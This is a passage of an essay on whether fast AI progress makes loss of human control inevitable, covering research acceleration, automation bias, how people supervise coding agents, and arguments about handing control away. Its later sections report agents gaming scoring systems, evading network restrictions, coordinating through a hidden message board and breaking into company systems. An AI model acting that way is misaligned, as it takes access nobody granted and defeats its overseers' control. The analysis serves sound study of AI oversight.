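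EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-specified tasks. Faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain this, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

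This is the closest of the 2026 measurements to the evidence required for the runaway argument, but it has serious weaknesses. Anthropic's models had previously improved rather slowly, so some of the acceleration may be catch-up. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimate of AI's share is harder to check. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

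If the estimate is right, AI must be much more than doubling the speed of the researchers' own work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and find better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, the methods have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.

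Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra used a simple economic formula in which the two matter equally:

pace of new methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

With the same computing power, making methods improve two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raised her rough estimate to ten times. Some of Anthropic's staff put the gain as high as twelve times in informal polls, but METR gave these polls little weight because people had answered without much thought.

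Cotra's formula implies a weaker bottleneck than the six-month wait does. Under the square root, a hundredfold increase in labour makes methods improve ten times as fast, and adding labour keeps raising the rate without limit, whereas a fixed wait caps it. If each description holds over a different range, an AI company could see large gains for some time before the wait became the main limit. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that finding does not cover later years.

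A doubled pace could also be a one-time gain, because a useful tool can speed up research once without making it keep accelerating. CSET notes that some observers see the use of AI in research as no more remarkable than the change from paper to spreadsheets. Distinguishing a runaway loop from a one-time gain would require seeing the pace keep rising, which a single comparison of the past year with earlier years cannot show.

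### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected much faster change, mainly because of METR's estimate. In the post *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), all the forecasters said that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

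The group estimated the date in several ways. A straight-line projection of models' research judgement gave July or September 2027. A projection of Anthropic's figures for automated work gave late 2027, and a projection of how much staff said AI helped them gave mid-2028. The group also used its detailed model of AI progress. It took METR's report to imply that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, and the simulated futures that matched this figure had a median date of February 2027.

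These methods agree fairly well, but several of them use data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had its own source. Less than three months earlier, the probability of an acceleration of at least 1.7 times by November was under 4% even in the version of the model with the fastest progress. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. The forecasters mostly concluded that the model was wrong but could not settle on a reason. This makes it hard to have much confidence in the model's next predictions, in either direction.

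Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two questions that the forecast treats as one: how soon AI will do all AI research, and whether progress will then keep accelerating without more computing power. He considers METR's findings strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence of an intelligence explosion. In terms of the earlier equations, the findings are mainly evidence about when the first cycle begins. They are weaker evidence about r and how much of each cycle is spent waiting, which determine whether later cycles get shorter.

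The pace could overwhelm supervisors long before anyone settled these questions. If progress became ten times faster, a six-week safety test would span more than a year's worth of progress at the old rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares such a period to one in which technology advances normally but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that the Americans would have taken a different and much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

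## How people supervise machines that are faster than they are

Unlike the negotiators of 1962, who knew they were in a crisis, people who supervise a machine spend most of their time watching it work properly, and they have to notice when it goes wrong. Premise 3 depends on how well they do this. Psychologists were studying the problem in control rooms and cockpits long before anyone built an AI agent.

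### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) found that when a computer controls a factory or aircraft, designers leave human operators two main jobs, watching the computer and taking over when something goes wrong. She thought people were badly placed to do either.

Engineers install the computer because it decides faster than the operator, weighs more factors and applies more exact criteria. Bainbridge called supervising such a computer "an impossible task". The operator cannot work out the right decisions as fast as the computer makes them, so she concluded that he cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules. He can only judge whether its decisions look "acceptable", and even this is doubtful if the engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

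People can sometimes supervise a machine that is faster than they are, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. A factory manager may not know whether a computer's production schedule is the best possible, but she can quickly see if it books one machine for two jobs at once. This kind of supervision works as long as the person checking can recognize bad decisions.

Operators' attention is also limited. Experiments going back to 1950 showed that even highly motivated people can watch a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. A classic remedy was to make operators keep a log of the readings, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The computer may also hide a fault by compensating for it until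 the fault is too large to correct.

An operator who notices a problem in time may still take over badly. Experienced operators bring a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may have become inexperienced again. He also has no feel for what the process has just been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, and the time it takes adds to the feedback delay.

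Bainbridge therefore sorted failures by how much time they leave the operator. If a process can safely run for several minutes while operators work out the problem, they can shut it down by hand. With less time, they may be able to use responses they have practised on a simulator until they no longer have to think about them. A failure that takes only seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, needs a reliable automatic response, however expensive. She wrote that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. So for the fastest failures she accepted premise 3 and treated premise 4 as a question for engineers to settle before they start the machine.

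The operators she described watched computers that followed written rules, so someone could at least trace a wrong decision to the rule behind it afterwards. A language model's supervisor has no such rules to consult.

### Automation bias

People also defer to machines when they could have checked them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias and first described in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt.

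*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission among 27 radiologists. The radiologists read 50 mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, and put each into a category on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

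| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment compared each reader's results under good and bad advice, so differences in skill between readers cannot explain the drop. Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of these images wrong. The percentages may not apply in hospitals, where few people would keep trusting a product that was wrong 30% of the time. The drop also includes both the harm from bad advice and the loss of the help that correct advice gives.

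Automation bias can weaken supervision even when the machine is not too fast for people. The readers in this experiment were looking at mammograms, which do not change while someone looks at them, and a slower machine would not by itself have made the readers disagree with it. Speed can also make the bias worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to check, and a machine that produces more in the same time gives them more to check. The same review describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which correct advice greatly improved their decisions and wrong advice made them less accurate than they had been without any. Explanations from the AI did not reliably protect people from wrong answers and sometimes increased their trust in them.

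Doctors do not always defer to a machine. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients in which only some doctors had a chatbot's help. If those doctors had been copying the chatbot, their clinical notes should have looked different from the other doctors' notes. A statistical test could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and the groups did not differ significantly in their diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the doctors would have done when the chatbot was badly wrong, which is when a supervisor is needed.

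### How people watch AI agents

Some of the most detailed data on how people supervise AI agents comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, Claude Code's default settings made it ask permission before each action, though users could turn this off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of their sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

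In Anthropic's interpretation, users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, good supervision means being able to intervene when it matters and does not require approving every action.

This is plausible, but the interruptions are weaker evidence than they seem. In a sample of interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help in 7%. Someone can interrupt often for such reasons without catching a dangerous action. Experienced users who have turned off approvals also can object only by interrupting, while new users can refuse a request. The interruption rate could therefore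 rise without anyone watching more closely.

People were also less involved in harder work. Among companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. But only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible, so a late correction could still have helped in most cases. Claude made these classifications itself, and Anthropic could not see any checks that its customers made elsewhere.

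The amount of output helps explain why people stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that one instruction set off about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average. Reading that much takes about ten minutes at the 238 words a minute that Brysbaert found for ordinary reading. The median turn in the other study lasted 45 seconds. An average and a median are not strictly comparable, but anyone who read everything would spend far longer reading than the agent spent working.

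Users concentrate on what the agent should do. They made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Expert users had the most to supervise, because the agent wrote about 3,200 words in response to each of their instructions, compared with 600 for novices.

### Reasonable trust and inattention

People may approve fewer actions because they have learned which ones need checking, or because they have stopped paying attention. We can't tell which from the approval rate alone. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, but a perfectly careful reviewer would do the same if 97% of the requests were safe and useful. Measuring attention requires finding out what people do when a request is dangerous.

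Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers who believed they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed.

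Anthropic published these results to justify making the automatic check standard, so it had an interest in showing that human reviewers do badly. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee about to delete her company's data. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been people who clicked faster, in which case fatigue does not explain the whole decline. But all the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Even if people guarding their own work caught four times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss nearly half.

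Users are much more critical of plans than of commands, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work. Many of them probably want something different, so this figure does not measure how well they spot danger. It does show that people who approve commands with little scrutiny still judge the agent's work. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, and deals with something the user cares about, while a command may be the fiftieth that day, in technical notation, and nearly all commands are harmless. It is reasonable for users to give plans more attention, as long as something else catches the rare bad command.

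Users' reasonable trust can turn into inattention when they let commands run without approving each one. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had created a rule that let some commands run without a permission request. A rule for one harmless command doesn't weaken supervision. But many users had exempted everything written in a common programming language, which in practice allows almost any command. They may not have realised how much they had stopped checking.

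Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, describe a similar drift in organisations, based on published research and interviews with 14 practitioners in security, AI and related fields. As agents prove useful, the people in charge review their output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done in total, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give away. This is expert judgement, not measurement, but it identifies a problem that approval rates cannot show. An engineer might have good reasons to approve each of forty changes to a system and still lose their understanding of how it works.

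### Supervising code without reading it

Programmers usually get another chance to catch mistakes after an agent has finished. They submit its changes as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the changes enter the shared code. Faster agents add to the work at this stage too. Anthropic reports that in organisations that adopted the automatic check, people who used it submitted about 25% more pull requests. If a team's work grows by that much and its reviewers have no more hours, each request gets a fifth less of their time. These users chose the check and may have been more productive anyway. The figure also doesn't measure whether reviewers missed more mistakes. Testing that would require planting errors in the code, as Anthropic did with commands.

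Many people who direct coding agents could not review the code even with unlimited time, yet their sessions succeed nearly as often as those of software professionals. In sessions that produced code, Anthropic counted a verified success for 34% of people in software occupations and 29% of people in other occupations. A success was verified if there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user.

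One of its examples is an accountant who has never used the programming language Python. She tells the agent exactly which rules a script must apply to the company's books, and she catches the unusual month-end case it gets wrong. She is judging whether the results are acceptable, which is the kind of check Bainbridge thought possible. It works well here because she knows what correct books look like. But she would probably not notice if the same script had left the books open to anyone on the office network. Measuring success by tests and user satisfaction would also miss this, unless one of the tests happened to cover it.

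### Warnings that people read too late

Even a clear warning is useless if supervisors read it too late to act. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers put a hundred AI agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others began to copy it. Some agents noticed the cheating and complained to the organisers, and one sent a technical report with a proposed fix. What remained of the contest collapsed about half an hour after the first agent found the trick, before the people running it had read the complaints.

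Half an hour may be too long a delay here. If the number of cheating agents had grown exponentially from one to fifty in that time, it would have doubled about every five minutes, and the delay condition would have given a supervisor less than eight minutes to respond. Someone on duty could still have read a short report and paused the contest in that time. The researchers could let the experiment continue because it ran in an isolated system. The experiment shows that a monitor, a complaints channel and a full record are not enough if nobody reads the complaints in time. It would be stronger evidence for premise 3 if someone had been reading them and had still failed, perhaps because there were thousands of complaints and most were mistaken.

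Understanding a warning can take much longer than reading it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2026 engineers at OpenAI saw signs of an incident involving the company's agents, but understood the wider significance of those signs only during an audit in July.

### Twenty seconds for a target

An air strike cannot be reversed, so approval is a person's last chance to correct a mistake. Diplomats and campaigners discuss this kind of oversight as "meaningful human control". *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by Article 36, a campaign group. The phrase has no agreed definition, but Liu and Xu take it to require that people understand the machine's decision, can intervene in it and can be held responsible for it. One definition they cite adds that people must have adequate time to make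 an informed choice.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. He based the report on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It said that its systems were tools for analysts and that analysts must examine each target independently.

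A person can read about 80 words in 20 seconds. If Abraham's account is accurate, the officers' check could not have caught the system's most likely error, a man wrongly marked as a militant. In his account, the officers hurried because their superiors kept demanding more targets. The system's speed did not require a decision in 20 seconds, since a name on a list can wait an hour for a second analyst.

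### What European law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people for loans. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), this oversight is meant to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards.

The article mainly places duties on the companies that build the systems. They must design each system so that an overseer can understand its abilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The overseer must also be able to stop the system safely, with a stop button or similar control, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed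 postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Some of these demands do not depend on speed. An overseer can learn a system's limits before anyone switches it on, and a stop button works on a fast system too, although the overseer still has to know when to press it. Staying aware of automation bias is harder to guarantee. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study presumably knew that software makes mistakes, and wrong suggestions still misled them. Speed matters most when an overseer needs to reverse a particular output, because it may no longer be reversible by the time the overseer gets to it.

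Gaube and colleagues distinguish two kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person corrects a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report. In systemic oversight, people study results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system, as a developer might after finding that it has been getting less accurate. People can carry out systemic oversight however fast the machine works, because they can examine totals and samples at their own pace, but it comes too late for patients the system has already harmed and protects only later ones. The researchers also warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

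A bank could therefore let a system decide a thousand loan applications a minute and have staff review a sample every week, provided the bank can find and reverse the wrong refusals. A weekly review would not help with a system whose individual mistakes are permanent. An overseer can reverse that system's decisions only before they take effect, so its developer can meet this part of Article 14 only by making the system wait for the overseer.

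## The view that control is given away, not taken

On the handover view, people lose control of fast machines only by deciding to let them act without waiting for an overseer. A developer who makes a system wait has also decided how much authority to hand over. Wiener, whose 1960 article supplied the reasoning behind the speed argument, also gave one of the bluntest statements of this opposing view.

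### Wiener's interview of 1964

*U.S. News & World Report* interviewed Wiener for "Machines Smarter Than Men?", published on 24 February 1964. Asked whether computers might some day get the upper hand, he said there was definitely such a danger and that it was essentially "intellectual laziness". In his view, people who worship gadgets or are unwilling to make decisions let the machine decide how they use it.

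If people turned out not to be smarter than their machines, Wiener said, that would be suicide and not assassination. He did not expect machines to learn more than people for a long time, if ever, and said that if they did, it would be because people had "ceased to learn". Asked whether machines could declare war and doom mankind, he answered, "If we let them", and added that they would not do it "unless we create a setup by which they will". His view of responsibility was now close to that of Samuel, who had told him that a machine's intentions are really its programmer's.

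This is consistent with Wiener's 1960 warning. The article is about what happens after a machine starts, when people may understand it too late to stop it, while the interview is about the decision to start it. Wiener used the same example in both, a learning machine in charge of launching nuclear weapons. In 1964 he also described what he would build instead, a system that shows people what would happen if they pushed the button and warns them when not to. However fast that system calculated, a person would still have to push the button.

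Speed hardly comes into the interview except as one of the computer's strengths. Wiener's explanation is psychological, so it doesn't cover people who delegate for other reasons. A general might hand over the launch decision because enemy missiles would arrive in ten minutes and leave him too little time to decide, rather than because he is lazy.

Wiener also guessed that people used computers intelligently in only 10% of cases. He evidently held people responsible for the outcome but was not at all confident that they would avoid it.

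### Decisions that people should keep

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who also taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should not give computers certain tasks, such as judging a defendant or treating a psychiatric patient, even if computers become able to do them. He thought these tasks required judgement that comes from living as a human being, and that calculation could not replace it. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks back into questions, and he was disturbed that some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automatic therapy.

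This is a moral argument, and it would apply equally to a computer that took a week over each defendant. Weizenbaum's book bears more directly on control where he discusses large programs that many people have patched over the years. Most of those people have left, and nobody now understands the whole program. The organisation depends on it but hardly dares to change it for fear of breaking something. Weizenbaum thought that what Wiener had described as a possibility had already happened in this way. Such an organisation can no longer understand or correct its machine, for reasons that have little to do with the machine's speed.

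### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and argue that staying in control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

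Narayanan and Kapoor separate the speed of AI research from the speed at which AI changes anything. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and other people and organisations decide whether to adopt them. Each stage has its own speed limits, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. A hospital may still spend months deciding whether to trust a model that writes 750 tokens a second. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control even when AI is far more advanced, and they think controlling AI will make up a growing part of people's jobs.

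On this account, premise 1 can be true of machines without being true of the changes they cause. But adoption is not slow everywhere. At Anthropic, AI took over most of the coding in well under two years. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate fits hospitals much better than AI companies, which can let a model write their code without outside approval. A runaway loop in AI research would begin in such a company.

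In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject with Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they now take self-improving AI seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. They reject technological determinism, by which they mean the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle to its effects. They find this belief among AI executives and, to their surprise, among some of the industry's strongest critics.

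They also reject defending existing institutions for their own sake. They ask, for example, whether clinical trials can become faster, since trials take years and will delay any drugs that AI helps to discover. This is sensible for medicine, but it weakens the reassurance that obstacles will keep change at a human speed, because obstacles do so only as long as people leave them in place, and people often have good reasons to remove them.

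### One delegation at a time

The most direct recent statement of the handover view comes from Rosenbacke and colleagues, who argue that control is "given away, one delegation at a time", by organisations in which nobody is in a position to say no. They distinguish technical control from institutional control. An off switch gives an organisation technical control, the ability to monitor and stop a system, but institutional control exists only if identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it.

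One of their examples is the Swiss bank Credit Suisse. FINMA, the country's financial supervisor, had broad powers over the bank. It used many of them and raised concerns for years, but it never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. FINMA said afterwards that its powers needed strengthening, so the case does not show that a lack of will was the only problem.

The delegations can be very ordinary. For example, someone sets up an agent to act whenever a certain message arrives. The agent stores the instruction but not the reason for it, and keeps running after that person has changed jobs. In one 2026 survey, 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents at work, and only a fifth had any procedure for shutting down old ones. The survey was done for a company that sells control tools, and Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that its figures are rough.

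If the figures are even roughly right, they are also a problem for the thesis. An employee presumably started each of those agents, but the organisation never agreed to it. An organisation can therefore lose control through its employees' delegations without deciding to delegate.

Rosenbacke and colleagues agree that companies are building AI systems faster than anyone can check them. They call this "a choice" that companies make because checking takes time and they are racing, and deny that the limits of science make it inevitable. This is an answer to premise 3, since it implies that the supervisor is too slow partly because nobody has given her the time she needs.

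### Three meanings of "inevitable"

People who disagree about whether loss of control is inevitable often mean different things by "inevitable". They may mean that physics makes it unavoidable, that competition does, or only that it is likely given how people behave.

Wiener in his interview, Weizenbaum, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Rosenbacke and colleagues all deny that physics makes loss of control inevitable under every arrangement of people and machines. They are right, because a machine that can act in a millisecond can also wait days for a person's answer. But if a machine is already running with no means of stopping it, and its errors double faster than its supervisor can respond, she will fail however hard she tries. Wiener describes the consequences of such conditions in his 1960 article, and in his interview he blames the people who create them.

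Competition would require companies to hand over control if every company that kept its checks lost its place to one that dropped them. Anyone could still refuse, but refusing would not change the outcome. Rosenbacke and colleagues largely accept that this describes the present, since each company can slow its own work but none can slow the others. They deny that it has to stay that way. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, goes further and writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation can change which uses of a technology are profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor treat arms races as one risk among several to reduce. Weizenbaum objected to talk of inevitability in general, because it lets people who build a technology feel they are not responsible for it.

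Narayanan and Kapoor reject the forecast that people are likely to lose control, at least as the median outcome, whereas Wiener feared it was true. The handover view does not settle this disagreement, because it describes how people would lose control, not how likely they are to lose it. Someone can consistently believe that people can lose control only by choosing to give it away and that they will almost certainly do so.

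### Rivals who would all rather slow down

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies saw a real risk that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. The full text appears in thezvi's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

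Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a well-known problem in game theory. Suppose two companies must each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives made-up values for how good each outcome is for one company, first in the prisoner's dilemma and then in a related problem, the assurance game.

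| Outcome for one company | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 4 |
| It races and its rival slows down | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It slows down and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 by slowing down together.

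In the assurance game, a company would rather share a safe slowdown than win a reckless race, so it wants to slow down if its rival does, but it may still race if it doesn't trust the rival. If it thinks the rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Slowing down is better only if p is above one half. With five rivals, any of which could spoil the slowdown by racing, the company needs a better than even chance that all five will slow down. If they decide independently, it has to be about 87% sure of each.

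So companies can all sincerely want to slow down and still race. Verifiable promises would be enough to stop the race in the assurance game, but in the prisoner's dilemma each company would break its promise if it could do so without penalty.

The companies' leaders have talked as though they were in the assurance game. On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also gain from persuading everyone to slow down, so these statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do.

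Their actions are more informative. Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic immediately committed to the first, which gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. This lets outsiders check the company's work but does not in itself slow it. The later steps would limit the rate of progress, and they need other companies and governments to take part. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for slowing it down. A company in the lead has less to fear from a slowdown that keeps the competitors in their current order.

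The signatures also don't show what most employees think. By one count thezvi quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's, and 2% of the staff at Google and its AI division. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names.

Defenders of the handover view can reply that competition acts through rewards, which people can change. If a law took 2 points from any company that raced, racing in the prisoner's dilemma would bring 2 points instead of 4 when the rival slowed down, and −1 instead of 1 when the rival raced. Slowing down would be the better choice in both cases, even if no company became more public-spirited.

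Amodei acknowledges, however, that certain kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult, and an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The companies therefore need the government's help, and its attitude has been mixed. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. But by November, a White House accord had recommended steps similar to Amodei's plan for outside evaluators.

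Countries have no common legislature to impose a penalty, and Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear losing the lead to China. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that rivals have checked on each other before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. That precedent is encouraging but incomplete, because inspectors can count missiles, while the signatories of the July statement wrote that the world still lacks the tools to pace AI development.

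Companies also add to the pressure on themselves by making commitments they are free not to make. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company that has promised to pay for chips for years ahead will find it expensive to leave them idle.

### Small steps that nobody adds up

Even without a race or a rebellion by machines, people might lose control through a long series of individually sensible decisions. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe this possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), observing that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. As AI systems take over more of this work, institutions need people less, and people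 lose leverage over them.

Small handovers can add up. If a company hands over 2% of its staff's remaining decisions every month, the staff will make only about 30% of the original decisions after five years, though little changes from one month to the next. Taking the decisions back may also become harder, because people who once knew how to make them have left or lost practice, as Bainbridge's operators did.

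Every step was still a human decision, but that does not show that people chose the result. Fishing crews that each decide only how much to catch can together empty the sea without any of them deciding to. If the handover view means that people lose control only when somebody decides to give it up, Kulveit and colleagues have described a counterexample. The view is consistent with their case if it means only that control passes to machines through human decisions, whether or not anyone intended the combined result.

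This view gives little support to the speed argument. A process that lasts years leaves plenty of time to notice, understand and act, so if a supervisor failed to stop it, speed would not be the reason. She might fail because no one had the job of tracking how much control had been given away overall, or because no single company or government could reverse the process without losing ground to others. The view depends on AI becoming able to replace people in nearly all kinds of work, and nobody has yet observed the whole process in any country.

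### Acting beyond what anyone granted

A more damaging objection is that a machine may take control that nobody gave it. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training agents and testing their hacking skills on its internal systems. The agents got round network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) reports that METR's investigation found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped the board, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

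A defender of the handover view can reply, in Wiener's words, that people had created the setup. METR thought the attack probably grew out of the agents' attempts to cheat their scoring system, and OpenAI had trained them to score well. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had similar though less severe incidents, and that both companies identified their own training environments as a source of the problem. Anthropic then blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

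This reply is right about responsibility, but it stretches the idea of handing over. OpenAI had restricted its agents' access to the network, and the agents obtained access it had decided not to grant. If "giving control away" covers every earlier act without which the loss could not have happened, then even building the machine counts, and the handover view can never be false. Its defenders can make the view testable only by limiting it to authority that someone knowingly granted, and the OpenAI incident is a counterexample to that version.

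The incident better fits a more modest claim, that people decide how much to risk on restrictions that may fail, for example by running capable agents on systems with some route to the outside world. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which failed when OpenAI's restrictions did, from institutional control, which their thesis is about.

The incident also gives the speed argument some support. The agents replaced their message board within days, while engineers took about two months to understand the signs they had first seen in May. But people could still respond at that pace, because two months is long enough to investigate if somebody recognises the need. People also regained control, though a United Nations scientific panel warned that this did not guarantee they could control more capable systems.

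Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 records of its past tests and found four incidents in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. In another case, its Claude Mythos 5 model kept acting as if it were in a simulation after seeing evidence that it had reached the live internet. The review suggests that such incidents may be rare, but a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect to see more of them.

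### Knowledge that nobody can take back

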